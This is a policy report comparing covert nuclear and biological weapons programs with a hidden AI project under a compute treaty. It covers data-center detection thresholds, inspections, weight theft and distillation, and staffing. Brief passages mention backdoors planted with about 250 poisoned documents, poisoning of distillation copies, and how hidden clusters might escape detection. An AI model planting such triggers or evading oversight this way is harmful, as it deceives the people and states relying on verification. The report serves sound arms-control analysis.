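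Another calculation supports the cafeteria figure. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, finds that making 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would take about 1,000 centrifuges of Pakistan's P-2 design, 500 square meters of floor and 200 kW of power. Each P-2 supplies about 5 SWU a year, so the plant would supply about 5,000 SWU, almost exactly what one bomb requires by Holdren's arithmetic.

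In a 2025 lecture at MIT, Kemp said that roughly 2,500 centrifuges, in a space the size of a school gymnasium, could make enough uranium for 20 bombs a year. That requires about 40 SWU a year from each machine, which modern European centrifuges deliver. The same number of P-2 machines would make enough for two or three bombs a year.

A centrifuge plant also gives off very little that outsiders could detect. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) puts its power use at about 160 watts per square meter, similar to a food-service building, compared with 10,000 for gaseous diffusion. Habib's plant works out at 400. Infrared cameras cannot pick out such a building. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in and hardly any uranium gets out. Nobody could detect the traces from more than a few kilometers away. Habib calculated that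 radio waves from the motors would carry about three kilometers at best. Searchers would need a rough location before any of these methods could help.

Other nuclear facilities are easier to notice. A reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so making a significant quantity (8 kg) in a year takes a reactor running continuously at about 22 MW, and that heat has to go into water or the air. Reprocessing spent fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas. The krypton already in the atmosphere quickly masks what a small plant gives off, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* finds that large-scale random air sampling might still catch it in time. Kemp's *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* suggests looking for the plants that turn uranium into gas, which may be easier to detect than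 the centrifuges they feed. According to *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), nobody had yet deployed a robust detection system, partly because of cost and partly because simple countermeasures might defeat it.

American intelligence agencies have a correspondingly poor record of detecting centrifuge programs. In the same lecture, Kemp estimated how long programs ran before the agencies found out: about 6 years for Iran, 16 for Libya, 21 for China, 26 for North Korea and 34 for the Soviet Union. The agencies discovered the Iranian and Libyan programs by watching the people involved, and North Korea more or less revealed its own. States needed only about two years on average to develop a usable centrifuge, not counting construction of a plant. Some programs went unnoticed partly because they were doing so little. Libya's ran very slowly, and North Korea's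 began as tinkering. Working slowly to avoid attention is a secrecy penalty, so a program that stayed hidden for a long time may still have been slowed by secrecy.

### Iraq, Syria and Iran

After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, which sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field that bends the paths of the lighter ones more sharply. The United States had used this method at Oak Ridge and abandoned it as inefficient. Much of the design was public, and Iraq could make many of the parts itself. But its large plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, used a lot of electricity and had produced very little enriched uranium by 1991. Iraq also spent money on a nearly identical reserve plant at Ash Sharqat.

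Tarmiya was big enough to notice, and American satellites had photographed it, but analysts did not recognize it as an enrichment plant. When the air war began in January 1991, coalition planners had two nuclear targets on their list. Inspectors later found more than twenty nuclear sites. Baker notes that some of the secret work took place in buildings next to facilities the IAEA was already inspecting.

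Syria built a reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, with North Korean help. American officials later said they had seen a large, puzzling building in satellite images but could not confirm its purpose until they obtained photographs of the inside in 2007. Israel destroyed the building that September. The site was poorly defended because air-defense batteries around an unexplained building would have drawn attention to it. Syria cleared away the ruins, denied there had been a reactor and did not rebuild it. Several years later, the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

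Iran's secret enrichment program had been running for more than fifteen years when an opposition group exposed its large plant at Natanz in 2002. Iran then built a smaller plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Western intelligence agencies followed the construction for years. Iran told the IAEA about Fordow in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced it. The plant's size was one sign that it was meant for weapons, because it had room for only about 3,000 centrifuges. First-generation machines supply 1 to 3 SWU a year each, so Fordow could have produced enough enriched uranium each year for between half a bomb and two bombs, but at most a twelfth of what a large power reactor needs.

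To hide its enrichment, Iran had to pay for tunneling and give up most of the scale it wanted, since it had designed Natanz for about 50,000 machines. Fordow did not start enriching until around the beginning of 2012, when it was already a declared plant with inspectors inside. The secrecy penalty is what these states gave up to stay hidden: an efficient method in Iraq, defenses in Syria and scale in Iran. None of these losses can be converted neatly into years of delay. The penalty does not include the consequences of getting caught, such as the Israeli strike at Al Kibar.

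### Al Hakam and the missing growth media

Iraq's biological weapons program relied on civilian cover. In the late 1980s, Iraq built a plant at Al Hakam, southwest of Baghdad, and produced thousands of liters of anthrax and botulinum toxin there before the 1991 war. It later told UN inspectors that the plant made animal feed, which was plausible because a fermenter can grow microbes for feed, vaccines or weapons. Inspectors visited the plant in 1991 but did not establish what it had been for until 1995.

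Inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons program largely through import records. Laboratories and factories grow microbes on nutrients called growth media. Using information from suppliers, the inspectors found that Iraq had bought about 40 tonnes in the late 1980s, far more than its hospitals could have used, and could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. After Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programs, defected the following month, Iraq also admitted that it had filled weapons with the agents. Inspectors destroyed the main production plant in 1996.

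Civilian cover of this kind takes little effort. Iraq didn't have to put Al Hakam underground or keep it small, and after the war it only had to do enough civilian work there to make the cover believable. The cover failed because hospital tests use a predictable amount of growth media to feed microbes, and Iraq had bought far more than that. Inspectors of a data center would need a similar figure, such as how much computing its declared customers really use.

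### How much power a data center needs

A standard Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. Adding a tenth for cooling and electrical losses brings this figure to about 1.4 kW. At that rate, 10,000 H100s need 14 MW and 500,000 need 700 MW.

| Facility | Power | Compared with the centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge plant, one bomb a year | 0.2 MW | 1 |
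| 10,000 H100s | 14 MW | 70 times |
| Reactor, 8 kg of plutonium a year | 22 MW (heat) | 110 times |
| 100,000 H100s | 140 MW | 700 times |
| 500,000 H100s | 700 MW | 3,500 times |

These figures suggest that, among the facilities that matter most today, those for AI are easier to see than those for nuclear work, although people often say the opposite because AI is software. A cluster of 10,000 H100s gives off more than half as much heat as a reactor that makes one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. It would fit in about 2,000 square meters, which works out at 7,000 watts per square meter, more than forty times the figure for a centrifuge plant and not far below the figure for gaseous diffusion.

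A covert centrifuge plant can be a small fraction of the size of a useful civilian one, because a bomb takes little enrichment work by commercial standards. Fueling one large power reactor takes about 110,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, enough for more than twenty bombs. A covert project at the AI frontier, however, needs a cluster comparable to those of the largest commercial developers.

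The comparison changes if much smaller clusters are dangerous. The centrifuge plant's 200 kW could power about 140 H100s. Running at half their rated speed, they would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under three months. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a cluster built from the latest Nvidia chips would need less power per H100e and be harder to notice than the table suggests.

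### How small a cluster outsiders could notice

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten assess proposed ways of finding hidden data centers. They conclude that outsiders could probably find most facilities of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody were trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They use a rounder figure of 1 kW per H100e, which puts their threshold at 10 MW.

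The best signature (a trace that outsiders can observe) of a facility with 10,000 H100e is its cooling equipment. It needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. At 1,000 H100e, the equipment looks like what many hospitals and hotels have.

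The threshold rests mainly on a single test, in which Joshua Clymer trained a program to find data centers in satellite images. It found every data center in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that level, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

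Deliberate hiding raises the threshold by an unknown amount. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a facility of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule it out. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unexplained. Epoch had matched only 15 percent of the chips to particular facilities, but it was looking only for large ones.

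A satellite detection threshold of 10,000 H100e might be nearly useless on its own for enforcing the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but adequate for the limit of 10^27 in two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined. Running at half speed, that many chips perform about 10^19 operations a second, so they would pass the lower limit in 28 hours but take more than three years to reach the higher one. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would reach the higher limit in under four months. Developers can also split some AI work among sites, so a project can use more chips than its largest building holds.

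Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them, seven of them from 2025. Six would use satellites to look for undeclared data centers, five would monitor electricity use, and five would protect whistleblowers. Two offer no method of finding hidden facilities. Most of the detail in the proposals concerns chips that inspectors already know about.

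### Telling a banned data center from a lawful one

A 14 MW building with large chillers in a satellite image is almost certainly a data center or something similar, but the world has many of those. A 2023 study estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, probably an undercount because it missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. It put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. Electricity records do not narrow the search much, because smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

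A building confirmed to be an AI data center may still be lawful. The chips that train a frontier model can also be used to answer customers' questions or run permitted research, and switching between these tasks doesn't change the building. Vaynman and Volpe's criteria apply here because lawful and prohibited clusters use identical equipment and a developer can convert one to the other almost at once.

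Once they reach the right building, nuclear inspectors have a much easier job than AI inspectors would. A state rarely has a peaceful reason to keep an enrichment plant secret, so an undeclared plant is itself strong evidence of a violation. Uranium also leaves particles behind. In Iran, the IAEA sampled three suspect sites and found processed uranium at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. AI chips carry no comparable trace of past training runs.

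An agreement could close part of this gap by making registration compulsory. The draft treaty would ban more than 16 H100e outside monitored sites, so inspectors who found an unregistered cluster would not need to prove what it had been running. They could compare the buildings found by satellite analysts with the list of declared sites and visit any that did not match. Six of the eight proposals provide for challenge inspections, which would allow these visits at short notice. Lawful facilities that look like AI clusters would still take up inspectors' time, but a visitor can tell an AI cluster from a cryptocurrency mine. By Baker's rough calculations, inspecting the data centers used for large-scale AI development would cost about the same as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less.

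Registration would not expose forbidden work at a declared site, which is closer to the Al Hakam case. To find it, inspectors would have to examine the computing itself. Proposals include measuring power use and network traffic, building reporting mechanisms into chips, and rerunning samples of declared work to see whether the results match. Each could also reveal commercial or military secrets. Daley warns that inspectors might learn how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how fast a country could mobilize its computing power. States would then share less, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead the other side to demand more access.

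Daley wants agreements to use methods that can confirm compliance and demonstrably reveal nothing else, but he doubts that anyone has shown this can work against a hostile state. Timing is also a difficulty, because inspectors who identify a forbidden training run after the model is finished and copied can no longer prevent it.

### The record of nuclear inspections

How well covert nuclear programs have been detected depends on what one counts. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) credits the IAEA and national intelligence agencies with keeping the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period since the Cold War. In MIT News' *Explained*, Kemp calls covert nuclear programs a major unsolved problem. Both can be right, because very few states have obtained a bomb without others finding out, but several ran secret plants for years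 before anyone noticed.

Baker's review shows that inspections have been strong at declared sites. In about fifty years, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's standard safeguards. As far as the public knows, no state has acquired a nuclear weapon while belonging to the treaty. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) also concluded that inspectors can verify declarations at these sites with high confidence.

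Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built undeclared facilities while under standard safeguards, and the IAEA did not notice them. Baker attributes this partly to the negotiators, who assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report such sites. The IAEA still relies on voluntary tips from those agencies and has no comprehensive search of its own. The stronger rules that followed the discovery of Iraq's program, known as Additional Protocols, let it visit suspect locations and take samples. Baker finds no known case of a state trying to build or run a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while these rules applied, so their clean record is weak evidence that inspectors would detect one. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under these rules had undeclared nuclear activities.

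For AI, Baker recommends starting early with an incomplete inspection system that governments can expand quickly once they have the political will. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Large data centers would be easier to spot by satellite than centrifuge plants, but inspectors would still need broad powers to visit undeclared sites, like those the Additional Protocols give the IAEA.

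### What a hidden facility gives up

The facilities in the weapons record suggest that secrecy will mainly limit an AI project's scale. A state that hides a thousand centrifuges can still make one bomb a year, which may be all it wants. But if a state can hide at most 10,000 H100e without much effort, its AI cluster will have about 1.5 percent of the computing power that xAI had at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult but possible, which would raise the share to about 15 percent. A covert project inside a declared data center could be larger if inspectors could not check what the chips were doing. The state might then give up almost no scale, and the main drawback of secrecy would be having to turn away customers to free the chips.

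## Copying: designs, model weights and hands-on skill

A covert project that cannot hide enough chips to train an advanced AI model might still copy another developer's model. Weapons programs also copied, with help from spies, black-market dealers and colleagues at other sites. Copying saved some programs years and others almost nothing, depending on how much work remained afterward.

### What Soviet spies delivered

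The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, and the device was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what the case might teach AI policy, reports that spies in the Manhattan Project passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the bomb design, methods of separating uranium isotopes and plans of the plant at Oak Ridge. Two spies supplied the design separately, which reassured Moscow that the FBI had not planted it. This reassurance mattered because the project's leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed.

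None of these pages could replace the fissile material. The spies sent some uranium-235, but only 162 micrograms, and the IAEA's significant quantity is about 150 million times as much. The Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and extract its own plutonium.

The stolen design, however, changed which material the Soviet Union could use. The United States and its allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. The poor ore left to the Soviets was adequate for making plutonium in a reactor, but separating enough uranium-235 from it for a simple gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Plutonium does not work in a gun-type bomb, so the Soviets needed the more complex implosion design, which the spies had provided. By failing to protect the design, the West weakened its own control over materials. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests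 that limits on AI hardware and secrecy about AI methods may similarly depend on each other. For example, a stolen method that needs half as much compute would double the value of every smuggled chip.

Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which implies a saving of two to three years. Michael Gordin doubts that they saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked and rechecked everything they received, though he accepts that the spies' information removed a lot of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* leans toward Holloway's view because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, but treats his figure as a subjective guess.

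Holloway's estimate fits the other early programs reasonably well. By Hymans's count, the Soviet project took four years, so adding Holloway's two or three years gives six or seven. Britain and France each took six. This is a rough check, since the countries differed in many other ways and British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project.

Saving even two years could matter a great deal. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared the United States would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans.

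Holloway also argues that the Soviet Union could make good use of the intelligence only because its own physicists were so advanced. Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview with a George Mason University researcher who studies weapons programs, describes how Libya failed to use centrifuge technology it bought from the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Much later, the equipment was still in its delivery crates. Nobody in the program knew how to use it, and Libya lacked the industry to make the missing parts. Copying therefore helped the Soviet Union, which could probably have built a bomb unaided, more than it helped Libya, which could not.

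### Skill that documents leave out

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi offer an explanation for failures like Libya's. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* describes their distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, store in a document or computer file, and copy. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody can. People acquire it through practice and by working alongside someone who has it.

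MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of bomb programs and designers' recollections to argue that building nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If they are right, the world could "uninvent" the bomb in a limited sense. Once every state had stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers had retired without training successors, the documents would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to rediscover part of the craft. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, included the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

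The timing of early bomb projects is consistent with this argument. Scientists on every project after the first knew a bomb was possible, and some had stolen designs or foreign help, yet none of the projects in Hymans's table matched the Manhattan Project's three years. If documents contained everything that mattered, some of the later projects should have been faster. However, the United States put far more money and people into the work than any of its early successors could, so this is only weak support.

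An American experiment in the 1960s suggests, however, that capable people can work out much of a bomb's design without an apprenticeship. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they never had to make the fissile material or build the device, and tacit knowledge probably matters more at those stages.

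Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites interviews from the mid-1990s in which American weapons scientists said it takes five to ten years to turn a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist. That may be true of the advanced weapons they worked on, but a state content with a crude weapon needs less of this skill. South Africa's whole program took only five years and produced a simple gun-type bomb.

### The move to Stepnogorsk

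Tacit knowledge seems to matter even more in biology, because living material reacts to small differences in handling and surroundings. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that a program can gather the relevant information and expertise and still fail to produce a weapon. Its main evidence is interviews with scientists from the American and Soviet programs.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet attempt to move an anthrax production process from the Russian institute that had developed it to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant received detailed protocols and samples of the microbe, but its staff could not make the process work. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only after a team of the original scientists came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's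 equipment, local conditions and staff took another three years, and the final product differed from the original.

She puts the total at five years, but her wording could also mean five years plus three. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) gives dates that support the shorter reading. Construction began in 1982, and a director arrived at the end of 1983. Core specialists and equipment moved from Russia between 1984 and 1987, and the plant got its result in 1988. Eight years would not fit between those dates. The plant was well staffed, with 350 employees in 1984 and about 800 by 1991.

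Five years is a long time for a transfer within one country and one program. Stepnogorsk was secret from the outside world, but the people who had invented the process could still go there and help. A state that had stolen the same protocol could not have invited them, so it might have taken longer or failed. But the Soviets were also setting up a very large plant, which would have taken some of those five years however good the instructions were.

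Civilian laboratories have similar trouble. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) describes two researchers who sat side by side and tried to transplant DNA into bacterial cells using the same reagents and method. The expert got 2,000 successful colonies and her colleague got 20. The paper also notes that the drug company Amgen failed to reproduce 89 percent of the findings in 53 major cancer papers. This is weaker evidence of tacit knowledge, because some of those findings may have been wrong.

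Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is mostly decades old, and newer tools might turn some of this skill into instructions that anyone can follow. In a discussion of her book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*), Lynn Eden asks whether the argument will survive modern gene editing. People now ask the same about AI systems that can guide a beginner through an experiment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a beginner cannot tell when such guidance is wrong, and that even perfect instructions do not give anyone hands-on skill. She adds that some knowledge belongs to a team as a whole, so no individual could pass it on.

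Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this in a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. That supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view of beginners, though a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. The trial is a poor guide to what a state could do in late 2026, because AI models have improved a great deal since it was run and a state program would employ trained scientists, who, by her account, are better placed to use AI advice.

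### Copying an AI model

An AI model is much easier to copy than a production process. A trained model consists of its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, and the copy works as well as the original. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A fast office internet connection of one gigabit a second can transfer that in a little over two hours.

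If another developer has already trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, a covert project can copy it in two hours and skip a training run that would occupy 10,000 H100e for more than three years. The limit on how many chips a state can hide therefore restricts which models it can train much more than which it can obtain by copying.

Running a single copy also takes few chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the one-terabyte model, and two standard eight-chip servers would hold it with some room to spare. The draft treaty would allow that many chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach the treaty's training limit, but they could run a copied model of this size on the first day. The limit on chips would therefore do little to stop a state from using a few copies of an existing model.

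The easiest models to copy are those whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that Chinese companies had overtaken American ones in these open-weight models. He estimated that Chinese models in general were about half a year behind the leading American models in April 2026. In December 2026, the best open-weight models were still Chinese. They were still some months behind the best models available to the public, and further behind the strongest models that the leading labs had not released.

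Secrecy makes it almost no harder to get an open-weight model, because downloading one is legal and ordinary. An agreement could not recall the copies already on people's computers. China is also only a short way behind in AI models, compared with three to four years behind in chips. This is partly because Chinese developers can rent or smuggle foreign chips, and partly because methods and models are far easier to move across borders than chip factories.

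A covert project that wanted the latest model would probably have to steal it. Theft can deliver an exact copy of a model that the developer has never released. Lohn gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos. China could not try out the model in April 2026, so it would have had to steal Mythos to learn what the model could do. He notes that many AI companies are young, have little experience of sophisticated espionage and make their money by giving huge numbers of people access to their systems. But a thief gets only the version that exists at the time. Keeping up with a developer that keeps improving its models would take repeated thefts, and each one would risk exposing the project.

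A thief would also have a version of Moscow's worry about planted designs, because a stolen model could contain a hidden trigger that changes its behavior in particular circumstances. The thief could quickly test how well the model performs ordinary tasks, without most of the laborious checking that Gordin describes, but ruling out a trigger is much harder. Lohn cites research showing that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant one.

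Developers can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. They ask it many questions and train their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused China of copying their models this way, and Lohn says it is unclear whether American law forbids it. The resulting model can acquire many of the original's abilities, but it is not the same model and may be weaker on anything the questions did not cover.

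Distillation takes more resources than theft, because the imitator needs a reasonably good model to start from and enough chips to train it. The imitator also needs continued access to the original model, which the owner can cut off or corrupt. According to Lohn, code that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 included a routine for poisoning models trained to copy its product. A covert project could not distill a model that its developer kept entirely in-house unless the project had already broken in.

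### What it takes to build the next model

After stealing a bomb design, the Soviets still had years of production work to do, whereas stolen weights are a finished product. But a thief cannot learn from the weights how the developer made them. Building a better model requires training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practices and is scored on, and data pipelines, the software that collects, filters and prepares training data. Engineers also have to tune the training code to their particular chips and network, then keep thousands of machines running together for weeks.

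Much of this exists as computer files, so a spy could copy it too, but it would still need adapting, as the anthrax process did at Stepnogorsk. Code written for a large cluster of Nvidia chips may run badly on Huawei chips, and it may rely on internal tools that the spy did not copy. Engineers can test software changes far faster than biologists can test changes to a fermentation process, so the adaptation should take much less than three years. There is no comparable AI case from which to estimate how much less.

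The judgment of experienced researchers is harder to copy. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that doctoral students learn a "taste" for good problems by watching how their advisers react to ideas. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, reports that advanced doctoral students at Berkeley have much better taste than new ones, and professors have better taste still. Nobody knows whether there is a similar gap between the best AI laboratory and the second best. If there is, a covert project could steal every file from the leader and still waste much of its computing power on unpromising experiments.

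The value of stolen knowledge also depends on what drives AI progress. If the scaling hypothesis is right, developers can keep making AI more capable mainly by applying known techniques with more compute. A covert project would then gain little from stealing ideas, because it would mainly lack chips. If progress instead depends on a few major insights, a spy could convey one in a short message, and it might help the project as much as the implosion design helped the Soviet Union. Even if scaling is the main driver, stolen engineering details could be valuable, because very large training runs need a lot of adjustment to work.

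Two developments could make AI know-how easier to copy than the weapons record suggests. First, companies are writing down more of how they work so that AI agents can use it. Lohn points out that a thief with the designs for an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine would still lack the decades of experience that engineers use to keep one running. As companies record that experience digitally, hackers can steal more of it. Second, unlike a stolen bomb, a copied AI model can write code and help plan experiments, so it supplies some of the skill that the thief lacks.

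A covert project that used copies for large-scale research would again be short of chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could run about 600 copies of the one-terabyte model, each on a group of sixteen chips. Each group could work on many requests at once, so the copies would amount to a sizable research staff. But the project would have no chips left to train a new model or test the copies' ideas. A legal developer with a million chips could run the same number of copies on 1 percent of its chips.

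### Matching and surpassing

Gan's model of a pause illustrates why copying would help a follower catch up with a leader more than it would help it move ahead. The follower takes twelve months to close a six-month gap. If it could copy the leader's best AI model, it would catch up in the time it took to transfer the weights and set up the chips. Moving further ahead would depend on its own research, which supplies only 19 percent of its progress at the start of the pause. At that rate, the follower would need about two and a half years to make the progress that the leader used to make in six months. Even if the copied model doubled the speed of its research, the follower would need well over a year.

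These figures are illustrative, but the same pattern should hold for a real covert project. Copying removes most of the secrecy penalty for matching existing AI systems, but much less of the penalty for surpassing them. The nuclear and biological programs therefore overstate how much secrecy would slow a state that only wanted to match existing systems, because even a program with a good design or protocol faced years of further work. They are a better guide to a project meant to surpass those systems, which would still need hidden chips and skilled people.

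How much this protects an agreement depends on when AI becomes dangerous. If the models that exist when a pause begins are already dangerous, a cheater that copies them may lose only weeks by working in secret. If the main danger comes from superintelligence that nobody has built yet, the cheater has to do the remaining research itself, because a leader that has paused makes no further progress for it to copy.

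## People: staff, informants and automated research

A covert project that wants to go beyond the AI models it can copy has to do its own research, and until recently that meant hiring people. Secrecy makes it harder to rely on people in three ways. The project has to recruit from a limited group of specialists, whom other governments can watch. Its leaders have to divide knowledge among teams, which slows the work and hides mistakes. And anyone who knows the secret may reveal it, so leaders hire fewer people than the work needs. This report counts precautions against leaks as part of the secrecy penalty, and leaks as part of the risk of discovery.

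### South Africa's hundred and Iraq's thousands

South Africa built its bombs with few people. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, its weapons program employed about 100 people in the early 1980s. About 40 of them worked directly on the weapons, and 20 built the devices. The rest were administrators and security staff. By 1989 the workforce had grown to 300, with about half on weapons work. Enriching the uranium took more people. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) puts the enrichment plant's staff at 250, who worked three shifts a day, seven days a week.

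Iraq's nuclear program employed several thousand people by 1990 and never produced a bomb. It was pursuing several enrichment methods at once, and Hussein Kamel's rival teams repeated each other's work, whereas South Africa used one method and wanted only a few simple bombs. Given these differences, the comparison doesn't show that small teams work faster, but it does show that a state can build a bomb with a staff small enough to vet and watch closely. Even with its large staff, Iraq kept most of its program hidden until the 1991 war.

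South Africa could keep the secret among so few people partly because it did not hide its enrichment plant. The enrichment research began secretly in the 1960s, in a small warehouse in central Pretoria. By 1970 so many people and organizations knew about it that the government stopped hiding it. The government announced the plant, said the uranium was for commercial use, and kept only the real purpose secret. Most of the plant's workers did not need to know about the bombs.

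Secrecy still slowed the weapons work. Only native-born South Africans with no other citizenship could get the necessary clearance. The weapons agency, Armscor, also had to make many parts itself because ordering them might have revealed the program, and it said that refining and retesting the design took several years as a result. Hymans's five-year figure for South Africa runs only to the first device, in 1979. The first device to meet Armscor's standards for safety and reliability came in August 1987, almost eight years later. Secrecy can't account for all of that time, because the standards were very strict and Armscor had already made a cruder bomb in 1982. But some of the delay it caused came after 1979, so South Africa's quick first bomb understates how much secrecy slowed the program.

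### The cost of dividing knowledge

The usual precaution against leaks is to tell each team only what it needs to know. A team with a problem then can't ask the people who have already solved it, and two teams may do the same work without realizing. Mistakes in how two teams' work fits together can go unnoticed because nobody sees both sides. Staff at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, for example, did not know enough about what they were making to store it safely.

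South Africa divided knowledge in the same way. In 1972 and 1973 a small team of its nuclear scientists worked on a gun-type device at a propulsion laboratory in the Cape Province, and an Armscor official later doubted that the laboratory's managers knew what the team was doing. There is no sign that this caused an accident, but if the managers didn't know the purpose of the experiments, they couldn't suggest better ones.

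The delay such divisions cause in a weapons program is hard to estimate, because bad management also keeps mistakes hidden. In the successful programs Hymans studied, scientists could tell their superiors when something was wrong. In a divided program, the scientist who could spot an error may never see the work that contains it, however tolerant the superiors are.

Keeping teams from knowing about each other's work would probably hurt AI research more than enrichment. A centrifuge team can work to a written specification for years without knowing what the bomb designers are doing. When a large training run goes wrong, the fault may lie in the data, the training code, the network or the chips, and engineers may need to look at all of them to find it.

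A covert AI project has to worry about people who have never touched the model weights, since an electrician who knows that the building exists can expose it. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that the strictest security rules would apply only to small groups working directly on frontier models, because most of a lab's work doesn't require access to the full weights. But he was talking about stopping theft from a project whose existence might be public knowledge.

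### Vanunu, Pasechnik and Kamel

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear center from 1977 to 1985. In October 1986, the *Sunday Times* of London published his account and photographs he had taken inside. Experts who studied the material concluded that Israel might have made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. American officials had already identified Dimona as a nuclear site by the end of 1960, and by 1974 the CIA believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, so Vanunu's account mainly changed what outsiders knew about the scale of the program. It came well over a decade too late to prevent the first bomb.

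Vladimir Pasechnik ran a biological research institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. He described Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that was developing biological weapons, including antibiotic-resistant plague. Western governments had suspected a Soviet program since at least 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. They had not understood how large or advanced the program was. When Pasechnik defected, Biopreparat had been operating for about fifteen years and employed tens of thousands of people.

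When Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995, inspectors had already dismantled most of Iraq's nuclear program and obtained Iraq's first admission about biological weapons. Much of the new information came from Iraqi officials, who expected Kamel to talk and wanted to disclose it before he did. They admitted that Iraq had filled weapons with biological agents, and they led inspectors to a chicken farm with hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. They also disclosed a crash effort in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. Kamel himself told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, which turned out to be largely true.

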